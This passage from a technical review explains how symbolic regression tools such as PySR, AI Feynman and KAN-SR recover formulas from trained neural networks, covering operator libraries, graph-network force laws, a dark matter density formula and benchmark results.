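PySR's default library is {+, −, ×, /}, with every operator at complexity 1. It can build only ratios of polynomials. SymTorch overrides this with {+, ×, inverse, sine, exp}, where sine and exp have complexity 3. Subtraction and division remain possible, at a higher cost:

| Function | PySR default | SymTorch default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x − y | 3 | 5, as x + (−1)·y |
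| x/y | 3 | 4, as x·inverse(y) |
| 1/x | 3 | 2 |
| exp(−x) | impossible | 5, as inverse(exp(x)) |
| cos(x) | impossible | 6, as sin(x + 1.571) |
| √x, log(x) or an if-then test | impossible | impossible |

SymTorch's default library suits oscillations and exponential decay, but leaving either default unchanged rules out square roots and sudden switches. Tan and colleagues changed SymTorch's default for the particle forces, dropping sine and adding subtraction and log.

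Researchers can add operators of their own, written as short pieces of code in the programming language Julia. Apart from its simplification rules, PySR treats them like the built-in ones. Cranmer's example is a law whose exponent changes at a threshold. Define cond(a, b) as 0 if a is negative and b otherwise. Then

x^(cond(x − 5, 3.4) − 2.1)

equals x^1.3 from x = 5 upwards and x^(−2.1) below. (The paper prints the second exponent as 4.5, but the formula gives −2.1.) The whole law takes nine nodes.

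A custom operator in PySR must accept every real input from −3.4 × 10³⁸ to 3.4 × 10³⁸, roughly the limits of the 32-bit numbers PySR uses by default. For inputs where it has no meaningful value, the operator should return "not a number", as the built-in square root does, instead of stopping with an error.

The researcher also has to define the operator for SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. SymTorch builds the replacement component from the SymPy definition, so if the two definitions differ, the network will run a different function from the one the search tested.

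### Smoother networks

A function with many sharp bends is hard to match with a short formula, whatever operators the library contains. In *Teaching the Teacher*, Dhar, Fong and Motani (2026) tested whether training the network to be smoother helps. They ran 50 trials on each of 20 public datasets. The component was an entire network with two hidden layers of 100 ReLU units. The evolutionary program gplearn fitted a formula to the network's predictions, using the operators {+, −, ×, /} and evolving 1,000 formulas over 10 generations.

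They compared ordinary training with two penalties on steepness. The Jacobian penalty is the average squared size of the network's slopes at the training points. The Lipschitz penalty takes the largest factor by which each layer's weight matrix can stretch its input and adds these factors up. This penalty limits the slopes everywhere.

Dhar and colleagues scored each formula by R², the share of the variation in the data that it accounts for. They reported that, on average, R² was 0.053 higher with the Jacobian penalty and 0.036 higher with the Lipschitz penalty than for formulas from ordinary networks. Both penalties improved the average result on every dataset, but unevenly. With the Jacobian penalty, three datasets account for more than half of the total gain, and the median gain is 0.028. Some of the gain may also come from having more attempts, because Dhar and colleagues used the training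 data to choose the best of eight strengths for each penalty, while ordinary training had a single version.

Making the network smoother also lowers its accuracy. On California house prices, the ordinary network had an R² of 0.77 and an average slope size of 35. A moderate Jacobian penalty cut the slope size to 0.39 and R² to 0.56, which is still better than the R² of 0.43 from fitting a formula directly to the data. Dhar and colleagues repeated this comparison with PySR instead of gplearn and found the same pattern.

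This is useful to someone who wants a formula for the data and can train a network to get it. It is less useful for an existing network, because retraining with a penalty produces a different function, and the formula then describes the new function instead of the original.

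## Force laws recovered from graph neural networks

Before training a network, a researcher can choose a design in which one component can hardly do its job without computing something that has a short formula. This is an alternative to retraining a network to make it easier to fit. Graph networks for particles are the best-known example. Experiments with them are detailed enough to show, in several cases, whether a search failed because it lacked an operator or because the component had no force law to find.

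### Why messages can match forces

Let e be a message and φ the node function, which predicts a particle's acceleration from its own features and the sum of the messages it receives. The training data contain accelerations but no forces.

Cranmer, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks*, sketched an argument that the messages must still match the forces, up to a linear transformation, if they have as few components as the forces do. Leaving the receiver's mass aside, it goes as follows:

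1. Suppose the network predicts perfectly for any number of particles. With a single sender, φ(e₁) = f₁, where f₁ is the true force.
2. With two senders the forces add, so φ(e₁ + e₂) = f₁ + f₂.
3. Therefore φ(e₁ + e₂) = φ(e₁) + φ(e₂). A continuous function with this property is linear.
4. If messages and forces have the same number of components, φ has an inverse, so e = φ⁻¹(f). The inverse is linear too.

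In two dimensions, each message component is then a weighted sum of the horizontal and vertical parts of the force. The weights are arbitrary because φ can undo the weighting, so the formulas for the 1/r force contain combinations such as 4.59Δy − 15.5Δx.

Because φ also takes the receiver's features as input, the linear transformation can differ between receivers. It can include division by the receiver's mass, which is why m₁ is missing from many recovered laws. Because training uses a fixed number of particles, n, every message can also contain the same extra constant b, which φ can remove by subtracting (n − 1)b from the sum. Many of the recovered formulas end in a small constant of this kind.

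A wider message, with 100 components for example, could carry the sender's position and mass and leave φ to calculate the forces. Cranmer and colleagues called this cheating, and in 2019 they looked for signs of it by training networks on four or six bodies and then changing the number of bodies. Under an inverse-square force in three dimensions, networks with more than three message components had errors that grew steeply as bodies were added, while networks with two or three components performed better. This would be expected if the wider messages did not contain forces.

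In a first distillation from the same work, Eureqa used only the operators {+, −, ×, /} and the inputs Δx, Δy, r and m₂. For a message component in a network trained on a 1/r force, it returned (0.46m₂Δy − 1.55m₂Δx)/r², which is the expected weighted sum.

### Eight systems and four kinds of message

In 2020, Cranmer and colleagues extended the experiment to six interactions between four or eight particles, in two and three dimensions: attraction proportional to 1/r and to 1/r², electric charges, springs with a natural length of 1, the same springs with damping, and a force that acts only beyond a distance of 2. They trained four versions of the network, which differ in their messages:

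- The standard version has 100 message components and no constraint on them.
- The bottleneck version has two or three components, to match the dimensions of the system.
- The L1 version has 100 components and a penalty on their average absolute size, which pushes unneeded ones towards zero.
- The KL version draws each of its 100 components at random from a normal distribution. The message function computes the mean and variance of that distribution, and a penalty pulls them towards 0 and 1, the values for a component that carries no information.

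PySR was run with the same settings on the most important message component for each of eight systems. In the table below, the number is the R² from fitting the main message components with a weighted sum of the true force components, so 1 means that the messages match the forces. A tick means that PySR recovered the form of the law.

| System | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
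| Charges, 2D | 0.016 ✗ | 0.947 ✓ | 0.004 ✗ | 0.185 ✗ |
| Charges, 3D | 0.013 ✗ | 0.980 ✓ | 0.002 ✗ | 0.425 ✗ |
| 1/r, 2D | 0.000 ✗ | 1.000 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.796 ✓ |
| 1/r, 3D | 0.000 ✗ | 1.000 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.332 ✓ |
| 1/r², 2D | 0.004 ✗ | 0.993 ✓ | 0.990 ✓ | 0.770 ✗ |
| 1/r², 3D | 0.002 ✗ | 0.994 ✓ | 0.977 ✓ | 0.214 ✗ |
| Springs, 2D | 0.032 ✗ | 1.000 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.883 ✓ |
| Springs, 3D | 0.036 ✗ | 0.995 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.214 ✓ |
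| Laws recovered | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

The standard networks predicted accelerations nearly as well as the bottleneck networks, with errors at most about a fifth higher on these systems, but none of them yielded a law. Prediction accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a component has a formula worth finding.

The charges are the clearest case of a failure unrelated to operators. In three dimensions, the L1 network had the lowest prediction error of the four versions, but its messages were almost unrelated to the forces. The force law is a weighted sum of terms like q₁q₂Δx/r³, which needs only arithmetic operators, and PySR recovered it from the bottleneck network. A richer library might have produced a formula for the L1 messages, but that formula would not have been the force law. Cranmer and colleagues do not explain why the L1 penalty worked for 1/r² attraction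 but failed for charges, whose force depends on distance in the same way.

The KL results are harder to interpret. In three dimensions, the springs and the 1/r² force both have an R² of 0.214, but PySR recovered only the spring law. This may be because the R² covers several message components while the search used one. Luck may also play a part. The table lists the KL network's result for springs in three dimensions as a success, but the paper's examples of failed reconstructions include a formula for that same system, 0.57Δy + 0.32Δz, which does not contain r. The KL networks also predicted much less accurately, with errors on the springs about 40 times those of the L1 networks.

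### A replication with pruning

Tan and colleagues repeated the two-dimensional experiments for charges, springs and the two power laws, and added a fifth version that prunes its messages. During training, SymTorch measures how much each message component varies over 10,240 sample inputs and gradually switches off the ones that vary least. The pruning ends 65 percent of the way through training.

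Each version had eight distilled message components, two per network. PySR recovered the right form for all eight in both the bottleneck and pruning versions, six in the L1 version, and four in each of the standard and KL versions.

Surprisingly, the standard version succeeded four times in the replication, after no successes in 2020. Some of the difference may come from the scoring, because Tan and colleagues accept a formula that contains only one of Δx and Δy. For the standard network trained on springs, both formulas contain only Δy, so together they do not describe the whole force. From the two-dimensional KL network, PySR recovered the 1/r law but not the 1/r² law in 2020, and the 1/r² law but not the 1/r law in the replication. With L1, one of the two messages for charges gave the right form in the replication, so the earlier failure was not inevitable. Results for versions other than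 the bottleneck and pruning seem to vary between training runs, but neither paper reports enough repeated runs to estimate by how much.

Tan and colleagues say the advantage of pruning over a bottleneck is that the researcher does not need to know the system's dimension in advance. But they describe the pruning as ending when the number of components matches that dimension, and give no rule for finding it when it is unknown. The 2019 paper suggested shrinking the messages while monitoring the network's error.

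The formula for one of the pruned network's messages about charges was

q₁q₂(Δx − 0.033)/((r + 0.036)r²) + 0.086

This is the inverse-square law with three small extra constants and no Δy term. Someone who knows the law can easily remove the constants by hand, but a researcher looking for an unknown law would have to test whether they matter.

### What the library had to contain

For the example formulas in the 2020 paper, Cranmer and colleagues gave Eureqa a large library: the four arithmetic operators, the comparisons > and <, powers, exp, log and IF. The operator IF(a, b, c) returns b when a is true and c otherwise. Powers, exp, log and IF had three times the complexity of the other operators.

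Most of the recovered laws use very little of this. For springs in two dimensions, with the L1 network, the result was

1.36Δy + 0.60Δx − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025

Apart from rounding and the last constant, this equals (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r), which is zero at r = 1, the natural length of the spring. For the inverse-square force in three dimensions, the bottleneck network gave (0.021m₂Δx − 0.077m₂Δy)/r³. Both formulas need only arithmetic because the researchers supplied r as an input, so although these successes are good evidence about networks and searches, they hardly test the choice of operators.

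The force that acts only beyond a distance of 2 is a better test. Eureqa returned

IF(r > 2, 0.15rΔy + 0.19rΔx, 0) − 0.038

for the two-dimensional L1 network. A library without IF and comparisons could still express this, since √((r − 2)²)/(r − 2) equals 1 when r is above 2 and −1 when it is below. Adding 1 gives a switch between 2 and 0, and the other constants can absorb the factor of 2. Counting every node as 1, the formula has 18 nodes with IF and 27 with this substitute, which is also undefined at r = 2. An evolutionary search would be unlikely to assemble the substitute, because most of its parts do nothing useful until the rest are in place.

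This is a single published example, because the controlled PySR runs left out the discontinuous force. It is also unclear which force the formula should match. The paper's main text gives a strength of r² beyond the threshold, which agrees with the formula, but the appendix gives a potential energy of (r − 1)², whose slope is 2(r − 1). Both put the threshold at 2.

IF also turns up where it does not belong. For the 1/r force in three dimensions, the standard network's message gave

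(0.041 + m₂·IF(Δz > 0, 0.021, 0.067))/r

A 1/r force does not change suddenly at Δz = 0. An operator that shortens the expression for one true law also gives the search more ways to fit a message that does not encode a force law.

A different choice of component can make the formula shorter without any new operators. Cranmer and colleagues trained another network to compute a system's total energy as a sum of single-particle and pairwise energies, and to derive the motion from that. A pairwise energy is one number, so the message needs only one component. For charges, the search returned

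0.0019q₁q₂/r − 0.0112 − 0.00143q₁ − 0.00112q₁q₂

Only the first term depends on position, so only it affects the motion, and it has the correct form. The energy q₁q₂/r has five nodes, fewer than any component of the force. This design recovered the law for charges even though the L1 messages had not.

Cranmer and colleagues also tried Eureqa on the raw simulation data, without a network. One resulting expression, for the acceleration of the second of six particles, fit very poorly and contained coordinates of the first, fourth and sixth particles but not of the second.

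### A formula for dark matter

All of these laws were known beforehand, but nobody had an exact formula for the density around simulated clumps of dark matter called halos. The target is the overdensity δ, which is the local density minus the average density, divided by the average. The data contain 215,854 halos, and the graph connects those within 50 distance units of each other, where a unit is about 3 million light years.

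They used the L1 version with 100 message components. After training, one component had a standard deviation of about 0.01 and the other 99 were below 10⁻⁸. Each neighbour's influence on a halo had shrunk to a single number. Eureqa then fitted the message function and the node function separately, and the two formulas combine into

e = Σ (C₄ + M_j)/(C₅ + (C₆·r_j)^C₇)

δ = C₁ + e/(C₂ + C₃·M)

where M is the mass of the halo, M_j and r_j are the mass and distance of neighbour j, and the sum runs over all neighbours. Refitted to the data, the formula had an average error of 0.0882. A formula designed by hand, which adds up the neighbouring masses within 20 units and multiplies the total by a linear function of M, had 0.121. A constant prediction had 0.421.

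The fitted value of C₇ is 20.3. No familiar force falls off with the twentieth power of distance, so the number needs some other explanation. Let R be the distance at which a neighbour's weight in the sum drops to half its maximum. The constants then give these weights:

| Distance | 0.5R | 0.8R | 0.9R | R | 1.1R | 1.2R | 1.5R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of maximum weight | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

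The formula counts neighbours inside a sphere of radius R almost equally and ignores those outside it. The hand-made formula does the same, but with an abrupt edge. Cranmer and colleagues explain the formula by saying that closer halos should have more influence, but that describes it only near the edge, since a neighbour at 0.5R counts for about 1 percent more than one at 0.8R. With the published constants, R is 0.07, which is far too small to contain neighbours if it is in the distance units above, so the fit presumably used rescaled distances.

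The large exponent is most likely a smooth approximation of a threshold. The library included IF and comparisons, which can express a sharp threshold, but a smooth one may fit better or have constants that are easier to optimize. The threshold may even come from the definition of the target, δ. Cranmer and colleagues computed δ from a smoothed density and mention a smoothing radius of 20 units. If the smoothing averaged over a sphere, a formula for δ would have to depend on which halos lie inside it, regardless of the physics of halos.

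The comparison with the hand-made formula is also uneven. The new formula has seven fitted constants, including the radius, while the hand-made one has three and a radius fixed in advance. The paper does not report results for the hand-made formula with a fitted radius, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the new form.

The form seems stable. In the test that held out the densest halos, where the formula did better than the network, Cranmer and colleagues obtained the same form, with an exponent of 21.3. They also ran the procedure without masses and got a similar formula that uses the speeds of halos instead. Its error of 0.120 matches that of the hand-made formula, which could be useful because astronomers observe speeds more directly than masses.

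### Newton's law from solar system data

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues moved from simulated particles to the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. They took positions and velocities at 30-minute intervals from a NASA ephemeris, a table that astronomers compute by fitting a model of the orbits to observations. The data are therefore realistic, but the model used to compute them already includes the known laws of gravity.

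The network did not receive the masses as inputs. Each body had one trainable number, by which the network divided the summed messages to get the acceleration. Because this division is fixed rather than learned, the messages have to be forces, and the receiver's mass cannot drop out of the formula as it did in the particle experiments. The network also made the force of body A on body B the exact opposite of the force of B on A.

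PySR received 500 examples of the learned force, with the distance as an extra input, and the library {+, −, ×, /}. After testing more than a hundred million formulas, it selected

F = −G·m₁m₂·**r**/r³

where **r** is the displacement between the bodies. This is Newton's law. Lemos and colleagues then put the formula in place of the message function and trained the masses again. The average error of the masses fell from 9.1 to 1.6 percent, and the predicted orbits became much more accurate than the network's own.

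Some masses remained uncertain because a body's mass cancels out of its own acceleration under gravity and can be inferred only from its pull on other bodies. Mercury and Venus have no moons and disturb the other planets very little, so the data barely constrain their masses.

The researchers acknowledge that they built in several assumptions. Newton's second law fixes the division by mass, his third law fixes the symmetry of the forces, and random rotations of the training data discourage any preferred direction. They also used logarithms of distances and forces inside the network. The search still had to find how the force depends on the two masses and the distance, which is a much smaller problem than discovering mechanics from orbits.

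### A transformer that predicts orbits without a force law

Vafa and colleagues obtained five wrong gravity formulas from a transformer, which has no component designed to represent a force. This is an instructive contrast with graph neural networks, provided that the errors came from the transformer and not from the symbolic regression search.

Vafa and colleagues gave PySR the operator library {+, ×, sin, cos, exp, inverse}, the inputs m₁, m₂ and r, and a maximum formula size of 20. Newton's law can be written as m₁·m₂·inverse(r·r), which has eight nodes, or ten with a constant in front. For each sample of solar systems, they ran PySR three times on 1,000 of the transformer's force predictions and kept the formula with the best score.

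As a control, they replaced the transformer with a simple model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities and predicted a force from the two most similar training examples. With the same library and test points, PySR recovered Newton's law for all five samples, so a missing operator cannot explain the transformer's results.

The control does not show what the transformer computes instead. The search could use only the two masses and the distance. If the transformer's predictions also depended on a planet's velocity, or on its position in the input sequence, no formula in those three inputs would fit well, whatever operators the search was given. The search would then return the best of many poor formulas, and that formula could easily change with the sample. Five different formulas are therefore strong evidence that the predictions do not follow Newton's law, but weaker evidence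 that the network uses five different laws. The paper lists the formulas without their errors, so readers cannot judge how well they fit.

Vafa and colleagues also give evidence that does not depend on an operator library. They trained copies of the transformer on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of the true masses, positions and velocities. The copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state. A network that worked from the Newtonian state should do neither.

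Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to how the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of numbers, random at first, so neighbouring bins started out as unrelated as distant ones. In the trained network, Liu and colleagues found that the best linear readout of a coordinate from these lists had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud of points. A network with such a poor map of space cannot accurately calculate the distances on which the law of gravity depends.

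Liu and colleagues then supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the inputs during training to keep small errors from building up. The resulting transformers predicted orbits by fitting ellipses to the past positions, much as Kepler did. Representations of force appeared only when they also restricted the transformers to the most recent positions. Over a short time step, the last two positions are enough to determine the next one under Newtonian mechanics, while fitting an ellipse requires a longer history.

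This supports the view that the problem lay in the network, and shows that it is not inherent to transformers. A network that fits ellipses can predict orbits very well without ever computing a force. Searching its components for an inverse-square law would fail for the same reason as searching the L1 messages for the law of charges.

The test may also be flawed because the further training that produced the force predictions changed the transformer's weights. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues that such invasive adaptation corrupts the physics a network has already encoded. If so, the five formulas describe the retrained transformer and may reveal little about the one that predicted the orbits. The graph network experiments avoid this problem because the researchers recorded messages that the trained network was already using for its predictions.

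## AI Feynman: using a network to split the problem before searching

In the graph network experiments, researchers designed the network to split the problem into parts in advance. AI Feynman starts from a table of data that doesn't show how the formula divides. It trains an ordinary network on the data, tests the network for signs that the formula splits into smaller ones, and searches for each of those separately.

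Makke and Chawla (2023), in *Interpretable Scientific Discovery with Symbolic Regression*, distinguish between inferring a formula directly from data and using one to "whitebox" a trained network. Distilling a component is the second kind of task. AI Feynman does the first, using its network only to help find the law in the data. However, the same tests can be run on any trained network, including a component that someone wants to distill.

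### From units to strings of symbols

Udrescu and Tegmark (2019), in *AI Feynman*, try their methods in this order:

1. Dimensional analysis uses the physical units to combine the variables into fewer, unitless ones.
2. A polynomial fit tries every degree up to 4, which only requires solving linear equations.
3. Brute-force enumeration tries strings of symbols, shortest first.
4. A neural network learns the data, and the program tests it for symmetry and separability.
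5. The program applies a function such as the square or the logarithm to the output or an input, and tries steps 2 and 3 again.

Whenever the network tests produce a simpler problem, the whole procedure starts again on that problem.

Dimensional analysis can greatly reduce the number of candidate formulas to search. For example, the formula for relativistic mass, m = m₀/√(1 − v²/c²), takes 12 symbols when written as a string without brackets. In terms of the unitless quantities m/m₀ and a = v/c, the right-hand side is 1/√(1 − a²), which takes seven. With 14 operator symbols plus the variables, there are at most 583 trillion strings of length 12 in the original problem, but at most 171 million of length 7 in the reduced one. AI Feynman solved this problem in 14 seconds.

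The enumeration uses three operator sets in turn:

| Size | Symbols, apart from the variables |
| --- | --- |
| 14 | +, −, ×, /, add 1, subtract 1, negate, inverse, square root, exp, ln, sine, cosine, π |
| 7 | +, −, ×, /, add 1, negate, 0 |
| 18 | the set of 14, with 0, absolute value, arcsine and arctangent |

The set of seven lets the search reach longer strings in the same time. PySR can fit constants anywhere in a formula, but the enumeration can solve only for one overall multiplier or one added constant. It has to build every other number from symbols, and 4π alone takes seven symbols.

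Transforming the output removes the outermost operator from the search. For example, the distance between two points is a square root, but its square is a polynomial, which step 2 solves immediately. The program tries the square root, square, logarithm, exponential, reciprocal, sine, cosine, tangent, arcsine, arccosine and arctangent. These transformations also extend the library slightly. None of the three sets contains arccosine, but AI Feynman recovered a formula for the apparent direction of light that has arccosine as its outermost operator. It took the cosine of the output and found the remaining expression by enumeration.

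### Testing for symmetry and separability

A function of two variables is additively separable if it is a function of one plus a function of the other. In that case, for any constants c₁ and c₂,

f(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁, c₂) + f(c₁, x₂) − f(c₁, c₂)

With gravity rounded to 10, the energy of a one-kilogram ball at speed v and height h is f(v, h) = v²/2 + 10h. This function passes the additive test at v = 2 and h = 3 with both constants set to 1, because f(2, 3) = 32 and f(2, 1) + f(1, 3) − f(1, 1) = 12 + 30.5 − 10.5 = 32. Kinetic energy as a function of mass and speed, mv²/2, fails the same test at m = 2 and v = 2, where its value is 4 but the sum is 1 + 2 − 0.5 = 2.5. It passes the multiplicative test, which multiplies the first two terms and divides by the third, because 1 × 2/0.5 = 4.

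The test needs values at four chosen points, and a data table rarely contains all four, so the network estimates the missing values. AI Feynman uses the variables' averages as the constants. It accepts a split if the typical mismatch, relative to the size of f, is less than 10 times the network's error on held-out data.

The symmetry test adds the same amount to two inputs. If the output stays the same, it depends on these inputs only through their difference, so that difference can replace both as a single variable. Similar tests detect sums, products and ratios. The program also tries setting two variables equal, solving the simpler formula that results, and dividing it out.

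Newton's law of gravity, with two masses, six coordinates and the gravitational constant G as inputs, goes through these steps:

1. Dimensional analysis reduces nine variables to six: a = m₂/m₁, b = x₂/x₁, and the four remaining coordinates divided by x₁. The unitless force is a/((b − 1)² + (c − d)² + (e − f)²).
2. The symmetry test finds that only g = c − d and h = e − f matter, which leaves four variables.
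3. The separability test splits the function into a times 1/((b − 1)² + g² + h²).
4. A polynomial fit solves the first factor. Inverting the second turns it into a quadratic polynomial, which another fit solves.

Written as a single expression, the law is a string of 29 of these symbols. After the splits, no enumeration is needed, and the only operator beyond polynomials is an inverse. But the splits require accuracy, so this problem needed a million data points and tolerated noise of only 0.001 percent, while many formulas that did not need the network required ten points.

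Someone distilling a component could apply the tests to it directly. The component returns an output for any input, so this requires no stand-in network and adds no interpolation error. But the component's variables may have no physical units for dimensional analysis to use, and holding some inputs at their averages can create combinations that never occur in the network. On those combinations, the component may behave differently than it does on real data, so a genuine split could fail the test.

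### What AI Feynman 2.0 added

The first version checked for a short list of patterns. *AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) looks for structure in the network's gradient, the list of its slopes with respect to each input. Suppose x and y affect the output only through some unknown function h(x, y). Changing a third variable z can then rescale the slopes in x and y but cannot change their ratio. If the ratio stays constant as z varies, this shows that such an h exists, even though its formula is still unknown.

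Relativistic addition of velocities is an example. Two velocities, measured as fractions of the speed of light, combine as (v₁ + v₂)/(1 + v₁v₂). When there are more velocities, the ratio of the total's slopes in v₁ and v₂ is (1 − v₂²)/(1 − v₁²), which does not depend on the other velocities. For four velocities, the program found the combination of v₁ and v₂, replaced them with it, combined the result with v₃ in the same way, and solved the remaining two-variable problem by brute force.

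A related test detects functions of the form F(g(x) + h(y)), for which the ratio of the slopes in x and y is a function of x times a function of y. This test requires further derivatives, so Udrescu and colleagues warn against using it with ReLU networks, whose slopes are constant between bends. To use it on a ReLU component, a researcher would first have to train a smooth copy.

The second version also replaces most pass-or-fail error thresholds with a Pareto front. It measures complexity and error in bits, which reduces the influence of outliers. A formula with k symbols drawn from n distinct ones takes k·log₂(n) bits, plus the bits for its constants. When the program recombines solved pieces, it discards any combination that is worse than another on both measures. These changes made it much more tolerant of noise. At a noise level of 0.1, the first version solved none of the 100 basic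 equations, and the second solved 73.

The Pareto front still depends on the operator library. For kinetic energy, it contained the classical mv²/2, Einstein's formula, and, between them, mc²(1/cos(v/c) − 1). Physicists wouldn't use this last formula, but it is a reasonable approximation. At half the speed of light it gives 0.139mc², compared with the exact 0.155mc² and the classical 0.125mc². The cosine appears because it gives a short formula with roughly the right curvature.

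### Where splitting fails

The tests can only separate variables from each other. For one formula it failed to find, AI Feynman 2.0 separated α from β but was left with α³e^(−α)·cos(α)·sin(α)·(cos(α)·sin²(α) − 1). The tests could not split this further because it has only one variable, and the expression was too long to find by enumeration in a reasonable time.

A missing operator can have the same effect on a much simpler piece. In another failure, the program isolated a factor of tanh(γ), but its library had no tanh. Writing it as (e^(2γ) − 1)/(e^(2γ) + 1) takes 11 symbols instead of two, and the enumeration ran for only a minute per attempt. The first version had more time and recovered a magnetization formula containing tanh, using its largest operator set and an input rescaled by a factor of 2. Splitting helps locate a missing operator, because the unsolved piece has one variable and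 can be plotted, but it does not supply the operator.

The program can also return a wrong formula because it is shorter. One probability distribution contains cos²(θ), which takes five symbols to write with only multiplication and cosine. The program instead returned cos(cos(θ)), which takes three and, after scaling and shifting, differs from cos²(θ) by at most about 0.02. The network's errors were too large to distinguish the two. An operator for squaring would have made the two formulas equally long.

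Udrescu and Tegmark traced both of the first version's failures on its harder test set:

- The power of gravitational waves reduced to a²(1 + a)/b⁵ times a constant. This is separable, but the fifth power made the outputs vary so widely that the network was too inaccurate to pass the test. Enumerating the unsplit string of 16 symbols would have taken about two years.
- A formula for the force on a charge near a conducting sphere needed 24 symbols, and about 100 times the age of the universe. Choosing units that remove a factor of 4π and adding an operator for squaring would shorten it to 10.

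The accuracy of the network depends heavily on how it is trained. *NestyNet. I. Physics Functions Are Hard to Fit with Neural Networks* (2026) compares training methods on a single Feynman equation, using the same 960-parameter model and starting point. Adam, a common method, reached a mean squared error of 3.38, while the best method reached 0.0000023.

Other failures come from the tests themselves. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Divide-and-Reduce in Symbolic Regression*, point out that a function of 2x + 3y fails the original symmetry test, because adding the same amount to x and y changes its value. Their test checks whether the ratio of its slopes in x and y is constant, and that ratio, here 2/3, also gives the coefficients. They also handle sums whose parts share a variable, such as xy + sin(yz), by holding y fixed.

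Another of their tests deals with products that have a constant added. This matters for distillation because many of the messages recovered from graph networks end in a small constant, which breaks the multiplicative test. Write f₁₂ for the value at the first choice of x and the second choice of y. For f = g(x)·h(y) + k, four values give the constant:

k = f₂₂ − (f₂₂ − f₂₁)(f₂₂ − f₁₂)/(f₂₂ − f₁₂ − f₂₁ + f₁₁)

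For f = xy + 5, with x and y each set to 1 and then 2, the offset is 9 − (2 × 2)/1 = 5. Deng and colleagues list such offsets among the forms AI Feynman misses, though Udrescu and Tegmark say in a footnote that they also check for an added constant. Deng and colleagues' main experiments take derivatives from the true formulas, so they are a best case for the tests.

For some splits, no test can determine the individual parts. If f(x, y) = g(x, y) + h(y), moving any function of y from h to g leaves the sum unchanged, so infinitely many pairs of g and h fit equally well.

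### KAN-SR: a library of one-variable functions

*KAN-SR* (Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez, 2025) keeps AI Feynman's symmetry and separability tests but replaces most of the enumeration with a Kolmogorov-Arnold network, which learns a separate one-variable function for each connection. The network has a single layer that adds up several units, each a sum or a product of these functions. The program then replaces each learned function with a match from a library of polynomials, trigonometric functions, exponentials, logarithms and forms from particular fields, such as x/(x + K) from biology.

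The network's structure supplies the additions and multiplications, so the library only has to cover functions of one variable. To choose among matches, the program can minimize the error times 5^Θ, where Θ is each function's complexity, set by hand. A function that is one unit more complex must therefore have an error at least five times smaller to be chosen, which corresponds to a selection score of 1.61.

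Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez acknowledge that the library may lack the function a connection has learned. When the layer and library can't express the best formula, their program often returns nothing that fits well, whereas evolutionary programs usually find an approximation. An obvious failure may be more useful than a plausible wrong formula to someone checking a library.

Having the right function in the library is still no guarantee. In a simulated fermentation, the true growth rate of the biomass X, fed by a substrate S, was

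30.87·X·S/((X + 121.87)(S + 105.4))

KAN-SR returned 0.25·X·S/(S + 103.51), which lacks the term for crowding at high biomass. The true law is a product of two functions of the form x/(x + K), which the library contains, so the data are a more likely cause of the omission than the library. With the simulation's starting values and yield, X cannot exceed about 7, so X + 121.87 varies by less than 6 percent, and the measurements contained 2 percent noise. Treating X + 121.87 as the constant 121.87 gives a coefficient of 30.87/121.87 = 0.25, which matches KAN-SR's result.

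### Recovery counts on old and new benchmarks

Udrescu and Tegmark built their main test set from 100 equations in the *Feynman Lectures on Physics* and added 20 harder ones from other textbooks. These are the shares solved, as given in the AI Feynman 2.0 paper:

| Test set | Eureqa | AI Feynman | AI Feynman 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 Feynman equations | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 harder equations | 15% | 85% | 90% |
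| 12 equations chosen for their modular structure | 42% | 42% | 100% |
| 10 probability distributions | 60% | 70% | 80% |

Udrescu and Tegmark report that the first version solved 90 percent of the harder set. They describe the 100 equations as effectively a training set, because they tuned the program on them. The published list of methods shows a network-based step for only seven of the 100, so the network contributed less to the perfect score than the method's reputation suggests. Without dimensional analysis, the program relied on the network far more and solved 93, which is the better guide for components without units. On a collection of rather arbitrary formulas, which have fewer symmetries to exploit, the first version solved 66.7 percent and Eureqa 48.9 percent.

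The data were also easier than real measurements. Matsubara, Chiba and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery*, note that most inputs ranged from 1 to 5, and that even the speed of light was a variable in that range. They rebuilt the 120 problems with realistic constants and ranges, and made a second version with irrelevant inputs added. The table gives the percentage solved for easy, medium and hard problems:

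| Program | Scoring | Relevant inputs only | Irrelevant inputs added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Feynman | original | 30 / 2.5 / 2 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| PySR | original | 60 / 30 / 4 | 20 / 5 / 0 |
| KAN-SR | original | 93.3 / 60 / 12 | 86.7 / 55 / 10 |
| PySR | revised | 86 / 46 / 17.4 | not tested |
| TiSR | revised | 100 / 78 / 42.6 | not tested |

AI Feynman's drop is severe, probably in part because inputs spanning several orders of magnitude make the network less accurate, as in the gravitational wave problem.

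*Fast Symbolic Regression Benchmarking* (Martinek, 2025) is the source of the revised scoring, which accepts more equivalent ways of writing the same formula. It also set the maximum complexity for each problem to 50 percent above that of the true formula, which helps the search. PySR's results under these conditions suggest that much of KAN-SR's lead on the problems without irrelevant inputs comes from the test conditions. TiSR, another evolutionary program, did better than KAN-SR at every level, though under the more generous rules. KAN-SR's robustness to irrelevant inputs is more impressive, but Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez tuned its complexity values during their experiments and do not say whether they used separate problems for tuning.

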